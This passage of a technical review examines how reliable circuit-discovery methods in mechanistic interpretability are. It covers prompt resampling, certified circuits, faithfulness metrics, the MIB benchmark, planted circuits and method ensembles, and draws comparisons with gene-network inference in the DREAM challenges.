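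Setting values to zero can mislead even without a mask search. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on a roughly constant signal from them, not on information about a particular city.

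Some evidence also suggests that the circuits are not just products of the search. Removing either A or B ruins the model's performance, so their edges matter in the full model. DiscoGP's training rewards that result, though, which weakens the evidence. Better evidence comes from ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time without training a mask. Its circuits also varied, but much less, when Chen and colleagues changed the order of the search. When the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, 174 edges, about half of an average circuit, appeared in every run.

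A useful control would be to run the same mask search on a copy of GPT-2 with scrambled weights. If the search found equally small and accurate circuits there, finding them in the real model would reveal little about what that model had learned. If it found none, the original circuits must at least depend on that learning.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute about interventions that may activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations could still be used to predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but not if the aim is to describe what the model normally does.

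### Different edges, same mechanism?

Two circuits may be the same mechanism even if the model uses all the edges in both. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. Jingcheng Niu is also an author of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

In their main task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to copy the target. They varied how common the words were and used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models. Circuits for common and rare words had different edges, which might suggest that the model handles the two separately.

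To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range and added them to the edges common to all the circuits. The added edges improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range, which suggests they were not very specialised. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

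They also copied the residual stream from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency range. These models therefore seem to represent common and rare words in the same way for this task.

To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for each method. Circuits for the same method overlapped by 79%, while those for different methods overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one method didn't help with the other.

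This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can share a mechanism, but it doesn't explain the two IOI circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits had much more in common, with average overlaps of 37% or more, so the shared edges could account for most of their performance. The 20 IOI circuits, by contrast, had only 11 edges in common. The transfer test wouldn't help either, since A and B already work on the same sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether a model contains several independent pathways, and say that testing this would require ablating several circuits. They also didn't study IOI or use a method that trains masks.

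A and B seem more alike when compared by components instead of edges. They share 64.2% of the components that appear in either, but most of this overlap arises because each circuit contains most of the model's components. A uses 67.7% of them and B uses 73.0%, so random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

A coarser view can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge from any component in the core shared by all conditions, the core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the core's own edges. They therefore recommend testing the exact edges, though they doubt that differences between edges always matter.

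Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem when comparing versions of a model trained to write steps in mathematical proofs. The versions seemed to have little in common when compared by groups of connections, but much more when compared by their ten top-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule chose the same ones each time. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the agreement fell sharply.

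### Comparing interpretations instead of edges

If edges are the wrong thing to compare, researchers need another way to tell whether two circuits do the same thing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Because nobody can check every possible model, Sun and Toneva use an approximate test called Congruity.

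The test uses variants of each model, made by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how the model does the task. It measures whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two models work differently, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant, which gives a score near 0. If they work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1.

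Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list before checking it, and two used counting to detect duplicates. Models with the same algorithm scored highly. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different IOI circuits in the two families.

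The intermediate score for the sorting algorithms reflects a choice about how much detail matters. Sorting in ascending order is a different procedure from sorting in descending order, but both algorithms sort first. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail. Two circuits can be equivalent at one level and different at another, so "one mechanism" and "many circuits" can both be correct descriptions.

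Congruity also requires a starting circuit to determine which parts of the model can safely be altered. If a task has several circuits, altering everything outside one may damage another. The result could then depend on which circuit the researcher found first. Researchers could still apply the comparison behind congruity to A and B by running each alone and comparing the activations.

### Why more interventions may not settle it

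Many candidate gene networks can also fit the same data, but only one is the cell's real wiring. Better experiments can rule out the others, as the knockouts chosen by REDUCE did in simulations. Noise, compensation and hidden variables may make this impossible in practice, but the biologist is still looking for the real wiring.

In a neural network, researchers look for a part of the known wiring that meets a definition of a circuit, and several parts may meet it. They can't choose between these parts by repeating the same test more accurately. The 20 IOI circuits resemble the candidate gene networks that Ud-Dean and Gunawan bounded from above and below, since 11 edges are in every circuit and 7,382 are in at least one. However, one true gene network lies between the bounds, while there may be no single correct circuit.

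More interventions can help if the definition requires a circuit to respond to them as the full model does. If we remove the edge that adds 5, the full model's score falls by 5, and so does the score of the pair that adds 5 and 2, while the other pair is unaffected. But if we remove the edge that adds 4 instead, only the second pair responds correctly. Only the complete network responds correctly to the removal of every edge, so requiring this of a circuit makes the answer unique but no simpler than the full model.

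A useful definition therefore has to specify which responses matter, and that depends on what the circuit will be used for. Either pair is enough to predict the model's answer in the example, but removing just one pair would not disable the behaviour, because the other would still have a score of 7.

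## How much does a discovered circuit depend on the data, the method and the score?

To find a circuit, researchers have to choose a set of prompts, an algorithm and a way to score the result. If another sensible choice gives a different circuit, the circuit reflects the choice as well as the model.

### Resampling the prompts

EAP-IG averages each edge's score over a set of prompts, so the circuit depends on which prompts the researcher happens to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem. The quantity to estimate is an edge's average effect over all the prompts that represent a task:

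μ_e = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

Here S is the patching effect of edge *e* for a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′. Researchers can only estimate μ_e from a sample, and a small error can put an edge on the wrong side of the cut-off for the circuit.

An edge's effect varies a lot between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

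To see how this affects circuits, they ran EAP-IG on 100 resamples of each dataset. Each resample draws prompts at random from the original set, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits' edges. Greater-Than is the date-completion task on which Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC.

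| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 67% | 88% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 39% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 34% | 76% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 42% | 74% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 33% | 51% | 85% |

Oddly, resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while individual edges are sensitive to a small sample. But on IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits from resampled prompts also disagreed with the full model's answer 66% of the time, compared with 15% for those from new prompts. A resample typically contains about 63% of the original prompts, so it shouldn't be that much worse than a new dataset of the same size. The experiments may have differed in some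 other way, such as the number of prompts.

GPT-2 small gives clearer evidence of instability, because its circuits disagreed with the full model on only 11% of IOI prompts, yet two of them typically shared only two-thirds of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its resampled versions overlap by more than 80% on average. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement met this threshold.

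### A guarantee of stability, and what it costs

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to decide which edges to keep. Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability *p*.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining prompts and record its circuit.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
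4. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, reject it if it is missing from more than τ, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit contains only the edges that the method keeps.

Suppose that *p* is 0.6 and someone replaces one prompt. The random deletion removes that prompt 60% of the time, and the replacement then makes no difference. It can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, so an edge that appeared in more than 95% of the circuits will still appear in more than 55%. In general, the majority can't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* prompts:

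r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The guarantee holds only with 99.9% confidence, because the 1,000 runs only estimate the true shares. Anani and colleagues state a slightly stronger theorem, that the method would make the same decision about the edge after the changes, but their proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side. With τ = 0.95, for example, an edge's share could fall from 96% to 94%, and the method would then abstain.

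On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30% for IOI, and 1% instead of 4% for Greater-Than. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones. However, Anani and colleagues reported the best of nine settings for each task and test set, which favours their method.

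The Greater-Than experiment used p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 50. This is a strong guarantee for a dataset of 100 prompts, since it holds even if half of them change. But each run then uses only about one prompt on average, so the method includes an edge in the circuit only if EAP-IG selects that edge for nearly every prompt separately.

A larger *r* requires either deleting more prompts, which leaves the algorithm with less data, or demanding more agreement, which causes more abstentions. In an image model, accuracy fell noticeably at r = 11 with 50 images per category, but with 1,000 images the method did well even at r = 59. Running the algorithm 1,000 times took about 1,000 times as long as running it once. Anani and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 times by storing and reusing each image's scores. The same shortcut should work for EAP-IG, which scores each prompt separately, but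 not for ACDC, where each deletion depends on earlier ones.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. If EAP misses an edge on every prompt because the model's response has flattened out, every run will omit that edge, and the omission will count as stable.

### When one dataset contains several mechanisms

Averaging over prompts assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and ask what one box contains. They then used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model:

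| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit hardly work on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. But the mixed prompts gave one circuit that works on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the high faithfulness scores could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

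The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made versions of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, then tested whether a circuit from one version was about as faithful on another as that version's own circuit. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The one-way cases don't necessarily show separate mechanisms, since a circuit for a harder version may contain everything an easier version needs. The totals mostly reflect the box task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs.

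Biologists face a similar problem when they pool different cell types. Suppose gene A regulates C only in blood cells, and B regulates C only in nerve cells. A network inferred from a mixture could contain both edges, although no cell uses both. Pooling can also create false edges. If genes D and E are both high in blood cells and both low in nerve cells, they will be correlated in the mixture even if they are unrelated within each type. Averaging patching effects can't create an edge in this way, because each effect comes from an intervention on a single prompt. But it can hide an edge, since an effect of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages to zero.

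Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. This resembles sorting cells by their expression before inferring a network, although they don't make that comparison. The grouping doesn't require task labels, and Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about where the model's mechanisms differ.

If a dataset mixes prompts that use two different mechanisms, the certified circuit would depend on how many prompts each run deletes. If each run keeps many prompts, edges from both mechanisms may appear every time, and the method will then certify the merged circuit. If each run keeps only one prompt, an edge that half the prompts use will get about half the votes, so the method will abstain on that edge and keep only the edges the two mechanisms share.

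### Does one method win everywhere?

DREAM compared gene methods on the same data with the same scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a similar benchmark for circuit methods. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and researchers submit circuits for scoring on private test prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit C is:

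f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here *m* measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the corrupted prompt's answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything patched and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues measure f at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and calculate two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Leaving out parts that work against the right answer can give a circuit an f of 1.5. This improves its CPR, but it worsens its CMD because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

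Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Sizes from 20% to 100% make up four-fifths of the area, while circuits below 5%, the kind researchers usually want to study, make up a twentieth. Two methods with nearly equal scores could therefore differ a lot on small circuits.

Arad and colleagues organised the 2025 shared task, which used this benchmark and received eight circuit methods from three teams. The table gives the CMD of two entries and several standard methods. One entry is from the team that discarded edges with inconsistent signs, and the other scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. A dash means no result.

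| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
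| Discarding inconsistent edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

As in DREAM5, no method was best in every case. Scoring whole paths was among the best methods on IOI in GPT-2 small but barely better than random in Qwen-2.5. Exact patching also did badly in Qwen-2.5, although it measures each edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it runs so slowly that they had to use fewer prompts, and partly because measuring each edge separately doesn't show what happens when many edges are removed together.

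However, circuit discovery has a safer default method than gene network inference had in DREAM5. Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, which blends prompts, came within 0.05 of the best CMD on every combination of model and task.

The ranking also depends on the score. A method that rates whole components instead of edges had the highest CPR on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, at 1.87, but a poor CMD of 0.33. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one seems to depend on the score. Entries that combined several methods did well on CPR, but the teams left many models and tasks untested.

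Two circuits with similar scores can also have very different edges. Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG on the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two combinations of settings that differed in the replacement values and in whether they summed an edge's scores or took the median. One combination gave 28 edges and the other 10, with three in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

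Circuits found with different settings still have some similarities. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings together in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. The circuits were all within the same small part of the model, but they contained different edges from it.

### What faithfulness scores depend on

Even with a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

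- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which positions in the text to change
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit and two others and found that seemingly minor changes in these choices often led to very different scores. One reason is that the choices change what the circuit has to do. For example, the averages that Wang and colleagues used already contain the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. An average over unrelated text would remove this information.

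The replacement value also affects which circuit a method finds. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP's CMD was 0.03 when it used values from corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. But they scored both circuits with values from corrupted prompts, which gave the first an advantage. A fairer comparison would score each circuit with both kinds of value.

Averaging the score over prompts can hide failures. If a circuit recovers 50% of the model's preference for the right answer on half the prompts and 150% on the other half, its average is 100%, even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt. Reporting the spread as well as the average would reveal this.

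### Circuits that matter for every task

A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Simple baselines have done well in gene research, which is a reason to compare a circuit with one for an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) made this comparison in five language models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and logic problems.

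For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's parts with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half the prompts. They measured consistency as the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the loss from removing other tasks' circuits:

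| | Attention heads and MLP layers | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific. On five of the six tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing random parts of the same types. But removing a circuit damaged other tasks about as much. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP layers. The model probably needs these layers to process any text, just as a cell needs certain genes to survive whatever else it is doing. Knocking out such a gene disrupts many processes but reveals little about any one of them.

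The neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, because the model relied on mostly different neurons for different prompts. One exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features in one model and got results similar to those for neurons. Replacing the removed parts with averages instead of zeros didn't change their conclusions.

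Rai and colleagues found that their addition circuit failed completely on the box task, which doesn't necessarily contradict these results because the two papers tested different things. Rai and colleagues selected edges and tested whether a circuit could do another task on its own, while Li and Subramani selected whole components and tested whether removing them damaged another task. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP layers connected in different ways, in which case their circuits would share components but not edges.

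The method also affected the circuits, and in one comparison it made more difference than the task. Li and Subramani repeated their work with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a different signal passed back through the layers. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

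### Testing methods on planted circuits

Faithfulness can't show whether a method has found the right edges, because nobody knows them in an ordinary model. The organisers of DREAM solved the same problem in gene network inference by simulating the networks. Circuit researchers can similarly build a model around a known circuit. The tool Tracr converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so the program's steps reveal which parts should be in the circuit. But most of the weights in a Tracr model are zero, which makes it very different from a trained model.

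Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic models to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a part of a new transformer, then trained the transformer with three goals:

- It should give the right answers.
- When they replaced the value of a step in the program and of the matching part in the transformer, both should give the same output.
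- Replacing the value of any other part should not change the output.

Gupta and colleagues' collection contains 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit. To check whether the models were realistic, they also trained ordinary transformers on 11 of the tasks. They ran ACDC with various thresholds, ablated the components it rejected, and recorded each model's accuracy. The planted models' accuracies followed those of the ordinary models more closely than the accuracies of the Tracr models did. This is evidence that planted circuits are useful, but it covers only small transformers that each learned a single simple task.

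The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues gives a more demanding test, because it compares methods on both a planted IOI circuit and ordinary language models. For the planted circuit, the score is the AUROC of each method's ranking of the edges:

| Method | Planted IOI circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
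| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the planted circuit but was the best of these methods in GPT-2 small. Information flow routes, which looks for similar inputs and outputs without interventions, tied with one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but was far behind it in both language models. Across the ten methods with results for all three models, the rank correlation between performance on the planted circuit and performance on IOI is about 0.65 for Qwen-2.5 and close to zero for GPT-2 small.

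Success on a planted circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a language model, much as success on clean simulated cells was weak evidence for gene methods. But the two tests also use different scores. AUROC measures how well a method finds the correct edges, while CMD measures how well the circuit it finds reproduces the model's behaviour, and a method might do well on only one of these. Measuring CMD on the planted model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score rather than the model.

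Planted models also lack some of the features that make circuits hard to find in ordinary models. The training by Gupta and colleagues discourages parts outside the circuit from affecting the output or compensating when a part inside it changes. It therefore tends to remove backups like those in GPT-2 small, and alternative circuits for the same task. Researchers could test how well methods handle these features by planting two circuits that can each do the task, or a backup that takes over when another part fails.

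## Does combining several methods give a better answer?

No method performed best in every case in DREAM5 or in the circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, so someone with a new dataset or model can't be sure which method to trust. One option is to run several methods and combine their answers. This works well if the methods make different mistakes, but it can't remove mistakes they all make.

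### Averaging ranks

The DREAM organisers combined methods by averaging ranks. Each method ranks every possible edge from most to least likely, and the combined list sorts the edges by their average rank. Suppose the true network is the chain A→B→C, and three methods rank four possible edges:

| Edge | Real? | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
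| B→C | Yes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 |
| C→B | No | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| A→C | No | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

Each method ranks a false edge second, but their average ranking puts the two real edges first and second. If all three methods had ranked the edges as method 1 did, the average would still have put the false shortcut A→C second.

How much voting helps depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. Suppose three methods each give the right answer to 60% of yes-or-no questions about edges. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 21 methods, it would be right about 83% of the time. But if the three methods always err together, a majority vote is still right 60% of the time.

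Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that most methods get wrong. If three independent methods are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. This could happen with the cascades and fan-ins from DREAM3, where many teams made the same mistakes.

For numerical scores, the benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the methods' errors. If *n* methods each have an error variance of σ², then:

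variance of the average's error = σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

Averaging three methods reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 3% if the correlation between their errors is 0.9. If all the methods have the same bias, averaging leaves it unchanged.

### Community predictions in DREAM

For DREAM3, Marbach and colleagues averaged the rankings of the best two teams, then the best three, and so on up to all 29. On the 10-gene networks, the average of the best five teams beat the winner. Nobody could have picked those five in advance, so a more useful result is that the average of all the teams would have come second. This is surprisingly good, because 11 of the methods were no better than guessing. The results on the larger networks were similar.

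In DREAM5, Marbach and colleagues averaged the 29 teams' rankings and compared the result with the 35 individual methods. The average came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. It had by far the best overall score because the methods that beat it on one network did worse on others.

Smaller combinations also worked. Marbach and colleagues drew methods at random and found that combining five was, on average, better than using one. When they combined 20, the result ranked first or second against those 20 methods in 98% of cases.

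Marbach and colleagues also grouped the methods by how similar their predictions were. Combining three methods from different groups worked better than combining three from the same group. Five teams entered methods that already combined several approaches. These were more consistent across datasets than other types of method, but they did not perform as well as the average of all the teams' predictions, perhaps because the approaches they combined were too similar. One of them averaged the ranks from correlation, mutual information and CLR, which is itself based on mutual information.

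Including poor methods did little harm as long as they made up no more than about 20% of the total. Adding good methods improved the average substantially, so researchers still need to develop better ones.

### Testing the predictions in the laboratory

The combined list for *E. coli* still contained many uncertain edges. When Marbach and colleagues kept the top 1,688, they estimated that about half were already known. The rest could have been errors or new discoveries.

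Marbach and colleagues tested 53 new edges from five transcription factors, each of which a particular chemical activates. They measured how much the chemical changed the expression of each predicted target, first in normal cells and then in cells without the transcription factor. If the chemical triples a gene's expression in normal cells but raises it by only 20% in cells without the factor, the ratio of the two responses is 3/1.2 = 2.5. They counted any ratio above 1.8 as support for the edge, and 23 of the 53 edges (43%) passed.

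The results varied widely between transcription factors. For purR, which helps control the production of some building blocks of DNA, 10 of 12 edges passed. For rhaR, which controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose, none did. Marbach and colleagues point out that the expression data covered many conditions that affect purR but none that tested rhamnose. No method could have learned much about rhaR from such data, so combining methods didn't help. But missing conditions can't be the whole explanation, because the data didn't include any tests with copper either, and four of seven edges still passed for the copper-sensing factor cueR.

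A gene that the transcription factor controls only through another gene could also pass the test, so the 23 edges may include indirect effects. Marbach and colleagues tested only the combined list, so the experiment doesn't show that the combination was better than the best single method.

### Voting across experiments

Voting can also combine results from different experiments instead of different methods. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* (Sinha, Tadepalli and Ramsey, 2021) deals with drugs that affect more than their intended target. Suppose a drug meant for molecule X also affects Y. If a researcher pools treated and untreated cells, X and Y will change together, which can look like an edge between them. Within either group, every cell had the same treatment, so the drug can't create this correlation.

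Their method, Learn and Vote, therefore infers a separate network from each experiment:

1. Start from 100 random networks and improve each one until it fits the experiment's data well.
2. Record the share of the 100 improved networks that contain each edge.
3. Average these shares over all the experiments, leaving out any experiment that directly altered the molecule the edge points to.
4. Keep the edges with an average above 0.5.

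Sinha and colleagues tested this on 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells, using data from nine experiments. Learn and Vote had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.76 for the pooled analysis from the original study and 0.52 for GIES. Across nine datasets of various kinds, it had the best or joint-best F1 score on five. Pooling worked better when each experiment had very few samples, probably because the network learned from each one was too unreliable.

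Off-target effects differ between drugs, so voting may well remove the errors they cause. But every vote comes from the same search algorithm, so voting can't correct that algorithm's biases.

### Ensembles of circuit methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined circuit methods for the contest that Arad and colleagues organised. They tried three approaches:

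- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's score from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends prompts and one that blends activations.
- The sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, then trains the masks for 1,000 steps.
- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from all four: EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG and the sequential ensemble.

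For the parallel ensemble, they also tried taking the highest or lowest score for each edge. The highest score works roughly like a union, since one method's support is enough to include an edge, and the lowest works like an intersection. The plain average gave the best results.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores rather than the ranks, because EAP and EAP-IG both estimate the effect of patching an edge. Edge Pruning's masks don't show whether an edge helps or hurts, so they had to recover the sign before combining the masks with the other scores.

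The table lists CPR first (higher is better) and CMD second (lower is better). The first two rows come from Arad and colleagues. Their figures for the third row differ slightly from those of Mondorf and colleagues.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 0.77 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 | 1.41 / 0.03 |
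| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 | 1.59 / 0.03 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 | 1.59 / 0.04 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 | 1.75 / 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 | 1.83 / 0.03 |

The parallel ensemble only tied with its best member on average CPR. It beat all three members on both IOI tasks but did much worse than the best of them on multiple choice, where the test set had only 50 prompts. The hybrid ensemble had the highest average CPR.

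The ensembles' higher CPR doesn't mean that they describe the model better. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does, and no ensemble had a better average CMD than EAP-IG alone.

Some of the gain may also come from Edge Pruning rather than from combining methods. Mondorf and colleagues don't report results for Edge Pruning without the EAP-IG starting values. They also tuned Edge Pruning's settings for each task, using a target that combined CPR and CMD.

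*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes another sequential method, HAP. It keeps only the edges that EAP scores highest and runs Edge Pruning on those. This makes the search smaller, but Edge Pruning can't recover an edge that EAP discarded. In the earlier example where C couldn't rise above 1.2, EAP scored every edge at zero, so HAP could lose the important ones at the first step. The sequential ensemble of Mondorf and colleagues uses the earlier scores only as a starting point, so training can still correct them.

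### How diverse are three versions of one method?

The parallel ensemble isn't very diverse by the standard of DREAM5. Its three members all multiply the change in a component's output by a slope and differ only in where they measure the slope, so they are more like three methods from one DREAM5 group than three from different groups.

The three methods make some different errors. When the response has flattened out, EAP can miss an effect that EAP-IG detects. But all three estimate the effect of patching one edge at a time, so they can all miss edges that can replace one another. Zhang and Wang found that most of attribution patching's error comes from the part of the network downstream of the patched component, and all three methods backpropagate gradients through that same part. Méloux and colleagues note that every method for finding sparse circuits has to average over a limited set of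 prompts and then decide which edges to keep. If the methods all use the same prompts, averaging their results won't remove the errors caused by the choice of prompts.

Researchers could measure how similar the methods' errors are by patching a sample of edges exactly, subtracting the true effects from each method's scores, and calculating the correlation between the resulting errors. Mondorf and colleagues don't report this correlation. If it is high, exact measurements are probably a better use of computing time than another gradient method. Zhang and colleagues used such measurements to correct scores whose errors tend to be in the same direction, which averaging similar methods can't do.

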